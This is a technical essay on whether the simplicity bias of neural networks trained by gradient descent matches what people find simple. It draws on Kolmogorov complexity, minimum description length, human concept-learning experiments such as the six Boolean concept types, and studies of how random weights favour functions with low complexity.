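# Whether gradient descent's simplicity bias matches human notions of simplicity

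## What the question asks and how simplicity is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Usually, a great many settings fit the examples equally well. Training tends to end at settings that compute functions that are simple by some measure, and researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. People also prefer simple rules and explanations, by their own measures. If both tendencies led to the same rules, a person could often identify and check what a network had learned. Whether they do depends on what "simple" means, because the same rule can be simple by one definition and complex by another.

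The question "Is the number of ones in this string even?" is short, and anyone who can count can answer it, but a network has great trouble learning to answer it from examples when the string is long. A network has little trouble learning a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by its own weight and adds up the results. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks learned linear functions of this kind first. But a person would have to list thousands of numbers to state the sum exactly, and a listener would learn almost nothing from them about which images score high.

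How hard an even-or-odd rule is to learn depends on the learner as well as the rule. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied two-layer networks trained on strings of *d* bits. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), training with a little noise in each step does no better than guessing, even after a number of steps that grows as any fixed power of *d*. If each starting weight is instead +1 or −1 at random, a large enough network learns the rule perfectly in a feasible number of steps. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, also learns such rules easily.

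### Weights, functions and training

A network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed step such as replacing a negative total with zero. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. θ determines the network's output for every possible input, and so defines a function, f_θ. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, call the map from θ to f_θ the parameter-function map.

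Many settings of the weights lead to the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes θ but not f_θ. So does doubling every weight going into a unit of the kind described above and halving every weight coming out. A measure computed from the weights, such as their overall size, can therefore change even when the function does not. For this reason, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* for measuring simplicity on the function.

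Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers on the examples are wrong. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − γ ∇L(θ_old)

where γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples, and the method then goes by the name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The formula contains no term for simplicity. A preference for simple functions has to come from somewhere else: the design of the network, the starting weights, the route that the steps take, or the data.

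Following earlier work, Paren defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number indicating how strongly some attribute is present. "Contains a wheel" can be a feature of a photograph, and so can a weighted sum of its pixels. The output of a single unit deep inside a network is also a feature, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

### Rules with three properties

Images are too complicated for exact comparisons, so much of the argument uses a small example. Suppose an object can be red or not, large or not, and round or not. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objects. A Boolean rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule corresponds to a string of eight bits, one for each object in a fixed order.

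Parity is the rule whose answer depends on whether the number of "yes" properties is odd or even. With three properties, the odd version gives "yes" for an object that has exactly one of them or all three. Abbe and colleagues code each "yes" as −1 and each "no" as +1, then define parity as the product of the codes, which is −1 exactly when the number of yeses is odd. A parity can also depend on only some of the properties, in which case the learner has to discover which ones count. Changing any property that counts reverses the answer, which is a large part of why gradient descent gets so little signal. Three properties pose no real obstacle, since a small network can fit all eight answers, but the difficulty of learning parity grows quickly as properties are added.

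The same example shows why a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. If a learner has seen the right answers for five of the eight objects, three answers remain open, so 2³ = 8 rules fit everything it has seen. Two of these rules can give opposite answers for all three unseen objects. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, draws the general lesson that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions that lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. The exact theorems depend on how the learning problem is set up and what counts as success. A bias toward simple functions is one such assumption, and it helps when the true rule is simple by the measure in question.

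### The shortest program

The most general measure of simplicity comes from the theory of computation. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at it in the 1960s. Fix a programming language U. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

C_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of program *p* in bits. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives two strings of 10,000 bits as an illustration. One consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop prints it. The other records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it.

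The definition seems to hang on the choice of language. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. For any two universal languages U and V (languages in which one can write any program at all) there is a constant *c* such that

|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof places an interpreter for V, written in U, before the shortest V-program for *x*. The result is a U-program for *x* that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on *x*. The same argument works with U and V swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses LISP and Python as the two languages and adds the small condition that the language must accept the other program unchanged after a fixed preamble. A universal language that required every bit of the program twice would fail this condition.

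The theorem is informative for large objects. The table of answers for a rule on twenty properties has 2²⁰ entries, or over a million bits. For parity, a short loop can print the whole table by counting the properties present in each case and checking whether the count is odd. Nearly all other tables of that size have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Bédard's counting argument shows that fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Parity on many properties is therefore simple in Kolmogorov's sense in any ordinary programming language.

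For small objects, the constant can be larger than the differences in complexity between them. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a 1965 passage in which Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, which he thought good enough for the text of *War and Peace*. But a rule on three binary properties is a string of only eight bits, so a disagreement of hundreds of bits is compatible with any ranking of the 256 possible rules.

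The reversal also occurs in formulas small enough to check by hand. We can measure a formula's simplicity by counting how many times properties appear in it, and compare the counts in two languages. One has "and", "or" and "not", and the other replaces "or" with "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both).

| Rule | Answers on the eight objects | Mentions with and, or, not | Mentions with and, exclusive or, not |
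|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 00001111 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and large | 00000011 | 2 | 2 |
| At least two of the three | 00010111 | 5 | 5 |
| An odd number of the three (parity) | 01101001 | 10 | 3 |

Parity takes twice as many mentions of the inputs as "at least two of the three" when the rules are written with "or", but it is the shorter of the two when they are written with "exclusive or". Both languages can express all 256 rules, and neither is wrong. The choice of language also matters in psychology, where researchers have used formula length to predict which rules people find hard.

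Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that simplicity depends on which operations a language treats as primitive. In Python, an endless string of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones. Neth imagines a "gruesome" language whose basic operations give the second string the shorter program. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. A speaker who took "grue" as basic would find "green" more complicated.

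The standard reply is that Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction, which gives more weight to continuations that short programs produce, and that predictions made with different languages converge as data accumulate. Neth answers that no computer can carry out the exact method, and that the computable approximations to it do not always converge. Sterkenburg adds that even two exact versions make predictions that never converge on some sequences. He also points out that if two languages are fixed first and the string then grows, the difference in program length per bit shrinks to nothing, but if the string is fixed before the languages are chosen, the difference "can be literally anything". A claim that a particular small rule is simple falls under the second case, so it has to be made relative to a named language.

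Kolmogorov complexity also has the drawback that no program can compute it. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number B. The second program would need only a fixed amount of code plus roughly 2 log₂ B bits to specify B, which is far less than B when B is large. But no program that short can print a string whose complexity exceeds B, so the first program cannot exist. Researchers therefore use substitutes, often the size of a file after lossless compression. These share its weakness on small objects. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that such estimates are less reliable for shorter strings.

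### Counting a rule together with its errors

Rules that people and networks arrive at are often only roughly right, and the length of a rule alone does not show what its mistakes cost. Two-part description length charges for both. For a hypothesis H and data D, in Grünwald's notation, the total is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rule and L(D | H) the number needed to state the data once the rule is known. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. Grünwald's own example is a curve through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large errors to record, a curve of very high degree passes through every point but costs a great many bits in coefficients, and the minimum usually lies somewhere between.

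For a rule that gives probabilities, the second part is naturally L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H), so less likely data take more bits to encode. If "red" gives the right answer for 95 per cent of objects, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per object. Over 20 objects that is about 6 bits, so an exact rule shortens the total description only if it takes fewer than 6 extra bits to state. Over 1,000 objects the corrections take about 286 bits, so even a much longer exact rule can shorten the total. A rule that best describes a small sample can therefore be a poor description of a large one.

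The first part, L(H), again depends on the choice of language. Grünwald notes that a hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another, which could make the procedure arbitrary. His practical remedy is to use a language weaker than a full programming language, one in which the shortest description can always be found. The drawback is that some regularities have no short description in the weaker language, as with parity in a language of "and", "or" and "not".

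### Four questions under one word

To ask whether a function is "simple" for a network or for a person can mean any of four things.

Here, a network's "preference" for a function is a probability. Mingard and colleagues define it as the chance that training from random starting weights ends at that function, among all functions that fit the training set.

Asking which functions a network learns first is different from asking which function it ends with. A network may match a rough linear rule early in training and then move away from it, and nearly every run may end at a function that training reaches only late.

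Whether a function has a short statement depends on the language used to state it, as the two columns of formula lengths show. Once a language is chosen, which functions have short statements in it is a mathematical question that doesn't involve networks or people.

A feature is readable if a person can describe it briefly, and well enough to predict when it is active. The description must be short when written in words the person understands. Being short in some other language isn't enough, because a few dozen characters of machine code may compute something that no reader would recognise.

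A match on one of these questions does not imply a match on another. Evidence that networks prefer functions with short programs, and that people prefer rules with short formulas, would not show whether a person could read what the network learned. Researchers often switch between the questions without saying so, partly because there are so many measures of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues list the size of the weights, description length, the number of flat pieces in the function, its frequency content and its polynomial degree. Paren adds the number of parameters a model needs to learn the function and how easily a linear readout can recover it before training, and finds no consensus on which measure defines "simple".

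Paren doubts that the choice of measure matters much in practice. All these measures reflect, in some way, the information needed to describe a function, so they are likely to rise and fall together outside carefully constructed cases. That may well be true of most functions, but measures that correlate across many functions can still disagree about a particular one, as they do in the constructed cases. Paren's own test features are parities over a randomly chosen half of *d* bits. Specifying the half takes nearly *d* bits, so the description gets longer as the feature gets harder to learn. The parity of all *d* bits can be described as "is the number of ones even?", which stays the same length at any *d*, but a network with Gaussian starting weights soon becomes unable to learn it as *d* grows.

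## What people find simple

People also have trouble learning parity from examples, even when it involves only three properties. Psychologists have studied what people find simple mostly by teaching them rules of this kind and counting their mistakes. They use the counts to rank the rules by difficulty, and have proposed rival theories to predict that ranking from some characteristic of the rules.

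### Six types of rule

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins ran the classic experiment in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961). They used objects with three yes-or-no properties and rules whose answer is "yes" for exactly four of the eight possible objects. There are 70 such rules, but only six types if we treat rules as equivalent when we can turn one into the other by swapping properties, or by swapping having a property with lacking it. "Red" and "not large", for instance, are the same type. In the table, the answers run from object 000 to object 111, where the digits stand for red, large and round. The last column gives the most objects that can be classified correctly by looking at only one property.

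| Type | Example | Answers on the eight objects | Best score from one property |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 00001111 | 8 |
| II | Red and large, or neither | 11000011 | 4 |
| III | Large if it is round, red if it is not | 00011011 | 6 |
| IV | At least two of the three | 00010111 | 6 |
| V | Red, but reversed for objects that are large and round | 00011110 | 6 |
| VI | An odd number of the three (parity) | 01101001 | 4 |

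Participants learned Type I fastest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally difficult. Type VI was the hardest. Someone who judged objects by overall resemblance should find Type II harder than Type IV, because no single property in Type II helps predict the answer. Participants learned Type II sooner, so they presumably noticed that only two properties matter and worked out how those two combine.

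Later work has weakened this result. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) summarises a 2013 review and series of new experiments by Kurtz, Levering and colleagues. They found that Type II was no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encouraged people to form rules or attend to particular properties.

Which categories people find easier to learn also depends on the stimuli. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 people on objects whose properties, like the brightness and saturation of a colour, are hard to perceive separately. With these objects, Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, likewise found that the advantage of Type II over Type IV did not replicate with objects that were harder to analyse.

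Pape and colleagues argue that the classic order is the special case, appearing when adults classify objects with clearly separate properties such as size and shape. In other conditions, they find the order I, IV, III, V, II, VI, from easiest to hardest, but their evidence for the whole sequence is uneven. Four rhesus monkeys found Type II harder than Types III to V, but that study averaged those three types together. Children aged 3, 5 and 8 found Type II the hardest of the four types they tried (I to IV), with no significant difference between Types III and IV. Both orders have Type I as the easiest and Type VI, parity, as the hardest.

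### The length of the shortest formula

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty of learning a rule is proportional to the length of its shortest formula. The formula may use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the total number of times properties appear in it.

The calculation of the length starts with a formula that lists every "yes" object in full. For four objects with three properties each, this formula mentions properties 12 times. If two of the objects differ in only one property, a shorter description that omits that property covers both.

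For Type I, the four red objects merge into two pairs, "red and large" and "red and not large". These merge again into "red", with a length of 1. For Type II, the objects merge into "red and large" and "not red and not large". The two descriptions differ in both properties, so the merging stops at a length of 4. For Type VI, no two "yes" objects differ in just one property, and nothing merges at all. The only saving is to write "red" once for the two red objects and "not red" once for the other two:

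red and ((large and round) or (not large and not round)), or not red and ((large and not round) or (not large and round))

By Feldman's count of variable mentions, the six types of concept have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the classic order of difficulty.

He then tested the idea on 41 types of rule in six families, with three or four properties and two to four objects in the smaller class. Participants saw drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. One screen showed every object at once, with members of the species in the upper half and non-members in the lower. It stayed up for 10 to 20 seconds, five for each object in the smaller class. Participants then had to classify all 8 or 16 objects from memory. Each of the 215 participants worked on one family.

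Accuracy fell as formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller class was labelled "examples" than when the larger one was. Length and labelling together accounted for about half the variation in accuracy between rules (R² = 0.50). Within single families, the fit of length alone ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. The high figures deserve some caution because two of the families contain only three types each, and three points often lie close to a line. Feldman reports that his account leaves substantial variation unexplained, especially with four properties.

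The labelling effect may explain why people learn "red and large" more easily than "red or large", even though both rules mention two properties. Each rule separates one combination of the properties from the other three, but that single combination is labelled "yes" under "and" and "no" under "or".

The exact match with the six types depended on formulas that were not all as short as possible. Feldman had used factoring and similar shortcuts to find them, because no practical method finds the shortest formula in every case. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter formulas for some of the rules, and with their lengths the measure no longer predicts the order. For example, the Type III rule in the table can be written as "(round and large) or (not round and red)", which has four mentions, the same as Type II. The next table compares Feldman's lengths with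 the true minimum, which can be checked by hand. The last column gives the lengths when the language also contains "exclusive or".

| Type | Classic human order | Feldman's length | Shortest with and, or, not | Shortest with exclusive or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 2nd | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 3rd to 5th | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 3rd to 5th | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 3rd to 5th | 6 | 6 | 3 |
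| VI | 6th | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With the corrected lengths, Type III should be as easy as Type II, and Type V should be clearly harder than Type III. People show neither pattern in the classic experiment. The lengths still match the broad trend in difficulty, including which rules are easiest and hardest.

### A language of thought

The last column is a bigger problem for the theory than the correction is. Once "exclusive or" is a basic symbol, the parity rule is as short as Type V and shorter than Types III and IV. Anyone who explains difficulty by formula length therefore has to specify which symbols the mind treats as basic. Many psychologists accept this and suppose that people form concepts by combining basic symbols in a mental language, called a language of thought. On this view, people infer the simplest expression in that language that is consistent with what they have seen (Wang, McCoy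 and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024, *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*).

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, turned the idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. The model gives every formula a prior probability, which is its probability before any examples are given. It builds a formula through a series of choices. It can add another alternative (joined by "or") or stop, and within each alternative it can add another condition (joined by "and") or stop. For each condition, it picks a property and then whether that property must be present or absent. The formula's prior is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

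Nothing fixes the probability *p* of adding rather than stopping, so the model averages over all values of *p*. Adding once and then stopping has an average probability of ∫ *p*(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/6, with *p* running from 0 to 1. If there are four properties, a rule that mentions just one of them has the prior

1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/288 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻³

The paper's factors multiply to 1/288, but it prints half that value. A formula with two alternatives of two conditions each, and a different property in every condition, has a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. If one property appears twice, so that the formula needs only three properties, the prior rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Short formulas have the highest priors, and among formulas of the same length, those that reuse a property have higher priors.

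Examples then change the probabilities:

P(F | examples) ∝ P(F) × e^(−bQ)

where Q is the number of examples that formula F gets wrong and *b* sets the cost of each mistake. If we take negative logarithms, the product becomes a sum of two costs, one for the formula and one for its errors. This is the two-part description length from the previous section, with the code for hypotheses supplied by a guess about the human mind.

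The model weighs the answers of all formulas by their probabilities instead of using only the best formula. With *b* = 3 it predicts error rates of 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 per cent for Types I to VI, which is the classic order. Type II comes out easier than Type III, despite the tie in length, partly because Type II reuses the same two properties. With *b* = 1, which penalizes mistakes less, the model makes Type II harder than Types III to V, because rough rules get more weight and Type II has no rough rule that beats guessing. This resembles what Nosofsky and Palmeri observed with hard-to-separate properties, but Goodman and colleagues say that the agreement may be accidental.

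The details of the grammar matter too. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, could reproduce the published results only after adding rules that force every definition to contain at least one real condition. They infer that the original model had similar rules and that its paper left them out for brevity.

Most of these experiments showed people at least half of all possible objects, so they tested how well people learn a rule more than which rule they choose when several fit. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with seven properties and 128 possible objects. The 47 participants saw three to six examples of a species and two non-examples, then classified all 128 objects without feedback. Most of the response patterns matched a rule with only one or two properties. One participant's answers agreed 97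 per cent of the time with a single-property rule that got one of the five examples wrong, although a rule about another single property fitted all five. Overall, this experiment is better evidence that people prefer simple rules when choosing among several that fit, because the examples were consistent with many rules.

People also don't always find categories easier to learn when a weighted sum can separate them. Among the six types, only I and IV can be computed by adding up weighted properties and checking the total against a threshold, yet Type II comes before Type IV in the classic order of difficulty. Medin and Schwanenflugel made the comparison more directly in a 1981 experiment that Goodman and colleagues reanalyse. People learned two classifications in which any single property gave the right answer two thirds of the time. A weighted sum could separate the classes in only one of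 them, and people made fewer mistakes on the other. Goodman and colleagues attribute this to the second classification having more informative rules of moderate length.

The choice of basic symbols also includes the choice of basic properties. Suppose objects vary along two continuous scales, and a boundary at one value of the first scale separates two classes. Rotating the boundary by 45 degrees leaves the classes geometrically just as simple, but a rule in terms of the original scales now has to combine both. The rotated version is considerably harder for people, and also for the model when its basic properties are the original scales. If its basic properties were the sum and difference of the two scales, the rotated version would be the easier of the two. Such a language is analogous to Neth's "gruesome" language, but here an experiment can show which language people use.

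### Explanations and shapes

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on Feldman's experiment, treated formula length as a measure of how natural a Boolean concept is and asked how far Feldman's result would extend to other kinds of learning. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested how well people learned classes of objects that vary in two dimensions. Some classes had a regular structure and others were highly irregular. Description length gave a good account of how well people learned them.

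In *Simplicity: A Unifying Principle in Cognitive Science?* (2003), Chater and Vitányi make the most general claim. They propose that the mind chooses among the infinitely many patterns that fit any finite set of observations by picking the one that gives the shortest description of them. Their evidence comes from perception, learning, memory and judgements of similarity. The theory is general because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description. No program can compute this length in general, so the mind can at best approximate it, and predicting the result of a particular experiment requires a specific code, such as formula length in a small logical language.

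The simplicity of a causal explanation is naturally measured by its number of causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, told participants about an alien with two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease that caused both or by two diseases that caused one each. When nothing else separated the explanations, people preferred the single disease. Lombrozo then told participants how common each disease was, and in some cases the pair was more probable than the single disease. People took the frequencies into account, but they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured two causes. Those who chose an unlikely single cause also tended to overestimate how common it was.

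Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes in total. By this measure, an explanation in which one event sets off three others is simple, although it mentions four events. This preference does not follow from formula length. A doctor's preference for diagnosing one disease rather than two could reflect a short mental description or a belief that coincidences are rare.

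In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity in Humans and Baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people six quadrilaterals, five of the same shape and one with a corner moved. People found the odd one out much more easily among squares or rectangles than among irregular shapes, even though the corner always moved by the same distance. Right angles, parallel sides and symmetry all helped. French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with no schooling showed the same effect, but baboons did not, even after extensive training.

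Sablé-Meyer's group followed this in 2022 with a small programming language for drawing shapes. The length of the shortest program for a shape predicted how hard people found it to take in and remember. The studies fit the idea of a mental language with geometric symbols, such as "same length" and "repeat". They also suggest that the human preference for regular shapes doesn't come just from having a visual system, since baboons have one too but don't show the preference.

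### Memory, attention and knowledge

A sceptic could say that no single measure explains these results, and that what people find difficult just depends on how much they can remember, what they attend to and what they already know.

Memory plays a part. Feldman's participants had at most 20 seconds to study up to 16 objects, and Goodman and colleagues describe his result as a finding about how hard concepts are to remember. Many psychologists explain such results with exemplar models, in which people store the examples they have seen and judge new objects by resemblance to them, without any rule. Nosofsky and Palmeri interpreted their participants' poor performance on Type II as confirming a basic prediction of these models. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, however, argues that people's ability to learn a concept depends heavily on its intrinsic complexity, and that theories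 that avoid abstraction have neglected this. Memory limits are also compatible with a preference for short descriptions, because they give people a reason to compress what they see, but this doesn't establish which descriptions are short for human memory.

Pape and colleagues make the role of attention precise with a measure that doesn't use formulas. It adds up the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains when someone knows none, one, two and all three of the properties. There are three ways to know one property and three ways to know two. If the learner always picks the most informative properties, the totals for Types I to VI are 1, 2, 2.31, 2.31, 2.31 and 3, which is the classic order. If we average over the choices, as for a learner who cannot single out properties, the totals are 2, 2.67, 2.37, 2.31, 2.60 and 3, which gives the other order, I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Changing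 only how the learner attends to the properties therefore reproduces both orders, which has not been done with formula length. However, the measure was built with the two orders in view, and the second has hardly been tested on other rules.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to set aside. Experimenters try to exclude it by using made-up objects and by varying which visible property plays which part in the rule. In ordinary life, as Tano and Abriola point out, people choose which features to attend to while they are learning a concept, and their choice usually determines how complex the shortest rule is. People can also use a concept they have already learned as a basic symbol in the next one, and Goodman and colleagues build this into their account. For example, the set {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13} looks like an arbitrary list unless you know what a prime number is, in which case you can describe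 it in one word.

No measure proposed so far predicts human difficulty for all people and all materials, but this does not show that human simplicity has no structure of its own. How hard adults find Type II depends on whether the properties of the materials are separable. Whether or not they are separable, adults find a rule based on one property easy and parity very hard.

### Learning a rule and understanding it

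In the experiments on the six types, people had to find the rule from examples, which is a different task from understanding a rule that somebody else has stated. Parity takes one short sentence to state, and anyone who can count can apply it. Yet people learn Type V more easily from examples, even though it is more awkward to put into words.

Parity is easy to explain in words for two reasons. English has words for counting and for odd numbers, so a sentence can state the rule without the ten mentions of properties in the logical formula. The listener also doesn't have to search for the rule. Someone learning from examples can usually start with a rule that uses one property, which is right more often than not, and then improve it. For parity, no rule that uses only one or two of the properties does better than guessing, so the learner has nothing to improve on until they think of counting.

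Research on language gives some indirect evidence that much of the difficulty lies in the search. Singh (2019), in *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation*, discusses sentences such as "Jan ate some of the cookies", which can mean "some, possibly all" or "some but not all". The second meaning is more complex by Singh's measure, and people are slower to arrive at it. They don't have the same difficulty when the sentence contains "only some", which states the second meaning outright. Singh concludes that the difficulty arises when a hearer has to choose the complex meaning over a simpler one that is also available. Interpreting a sentence differs from learning a rule, so the parallel is only suggestive.

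Singh's examples also show that an idea expressed in a short sentence can need a much longer logical formula. "Exactly one of these ten" is easy to say and understand, but writing it as a list of alternatives with "and", "or" and "not" takes 100 mentions of the items, because each of the ten alternatives has to include one item and exclude the other nine.

The distinction matters for anyone trying to work out what a feature inside a network responds to. A common method is to look at inputs that activate the feature and guess what they have in common, which is much like the task Shepard's participants faced. A feature that computed parity could be described in one sentence, but a person could still study the examples for a long time without finding that description.

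## Simple functions occupy more of a network's parameter space

Goodman and colleagues' model of human learners gives every formula a prior probability before any examples arrive. A neural network has something similar. Its weights start at random values, so it computes a function even before training, and random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

### Drawing weights at random

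In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how often randomly chosen parameters produce each function in a small network. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero, and one yes-or-no output. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such strings. The network can compute almost all of them.

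The procedure is simple. Draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian. Run the network on all 128 objects and write down its answers. Then repeat this many times and count. The share of draws that give function f is an estimate of its prior probability:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the density from which the weights are drawn, and 1[f_θ = f] equals 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the size of the region of parameter space that the parameter-function map sends to f, weighted by p(θ).

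Many functions appeared more than once in samples of up to 10¹⁰ draws. If all functions were equally probable, no feasible number of draws would produce a repeat. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common should appear about once in 89 draws. If the same law holds for all functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because 10¹⁰ draws are too few to measure the probabilities of functions much rarer than one in 10¹⁰. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the relationship between probability and rank.

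### Why a frequent function must be simple

The frequent functions were also simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 for a wide class of maps with random inputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is a practical stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of the string of answers, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

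The bound holds because a function that comes up frequently has a short description. Suppose f comes up once in 1,024 draws. A program containing the network's design could compute every function's probability and give shorter codewords to more frequent functions, as Morse code does with letters. In an efficient code, f gets a codeword of about log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The program and the codeword together produce f, so the complexity of f is at most about 10 bits plus the length *c* of the program. In general, K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, which rearranges into the bound with *a* = 1 and *b* = *c*. A network's design can be described in few bits, so *c* is small compared with the complexity of a typical function on many inputs. It may not be small compared with the complexity of a table of only 128 answers, so experiments are needed to show whether the bound is informative there.

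The bound also applies only if there are many more settings of the weights than functions, the map is nonlinear, and the map doesn't mainly produce strings like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to any compression method. Even then, the bound only limits the form a bias can take and doesn't prove that a map is biased.

The argument also works in only one direction. A frequent function must have a short description, but a function with a short description that doesn't depend on the network can still be extremely rare. For example, random weights hardly ever compute parity on seven properties. Such functions lie far below the bound, but together they account for little of the total probability, because a typical draw gives a function close to the bound.

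### Scoring a truth table by compression

As their stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression method published in 1976. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch, starting where the last word ended, that has not appeared earlier in the string. The earlier appearance may overlap the stretch itself as long as it starts sooner. For a string *x* of length *n*, the score is

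K_LZ(x) = log₂ n × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

where N is the number of words. A string of all zeros or all ones scores log₂ n.

The rule "red" from the three-property example has the table 00001111. The first word is 0. Starting from the second digit, 0, 00 and 000 have already appeared but 0001 has not, so 0001 is the second word. The remaining 111 has also appeared before, but it counts as the last word because the string ends there. The reversed string also has three words, so the score is log₂ 8 × 3 = 9. Parity has five words in each direction, so it scores 15.

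| Rule | Answers | Words, forwards | Words, backwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 00000000 | | | 3 |
| Red | 00001111 | 0, 0001, 111 | 1, 1110, 000 | 9 |
| Large | 00110011 | 0, 01, 10, 011 | 1, 10, 01, 100 | 12 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 1 | 1, 0, 01, 011, 0 | 15 |

"Red" and "large" both check a single property, but they get different scores because the list of objects happens to put colour first and size second. Listing size first would swap the scores. But in a fully connected network, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the starting weights for each input come from the same distribution, so "red" and "large" have exactly the same P(f).

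Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the inputs is not part of the function, but argue that it has a negligible effect if the order is simple. This seems fair for objects with seven properties, listed in numerical order. Rules that check one property then score 21 or 28, while most of the 2¹²⁸ tables score well over 100. If the objects were listed in a scrambled order, even "red" would look random. The scores can support a broad trend across many functions, but they are a poor guide to which of two small rules is simpler.

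In 10⁸ draws, every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv score. Probability also generally fell as other measures of complexity rose. One was the number of operations in a minimised Boolean expression, which is related to the formula length used in the human experiments. Another was how often changing one or two properties changes the answer. The measures correlate with each other, but not perfectly, and the researchers leave open which one best captures the regularities in real data.

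### Complex functions are far more numerous

People often summarise these results by saying that networks prefer simple functions. One objection to this summary is that even if any given simple function is more probable than any given complex one, a random draw may still nearly always be complex, because there are so many more complex functions.

The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. The probability P(K) of drawing a function of complexity K is that number multiplied by the typical probability of each such function. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the bias is a little weaker, so that each has a probability of about 2^(−0.9K), then P(K) grows as 2^(0.1K). Drawing a function of complexity 140 is then about 1,000 times as likely as drawing one of complexity 40, although each individual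 function of complexity 140 is 2⁹⁰ times less likely than one of complexity 40.

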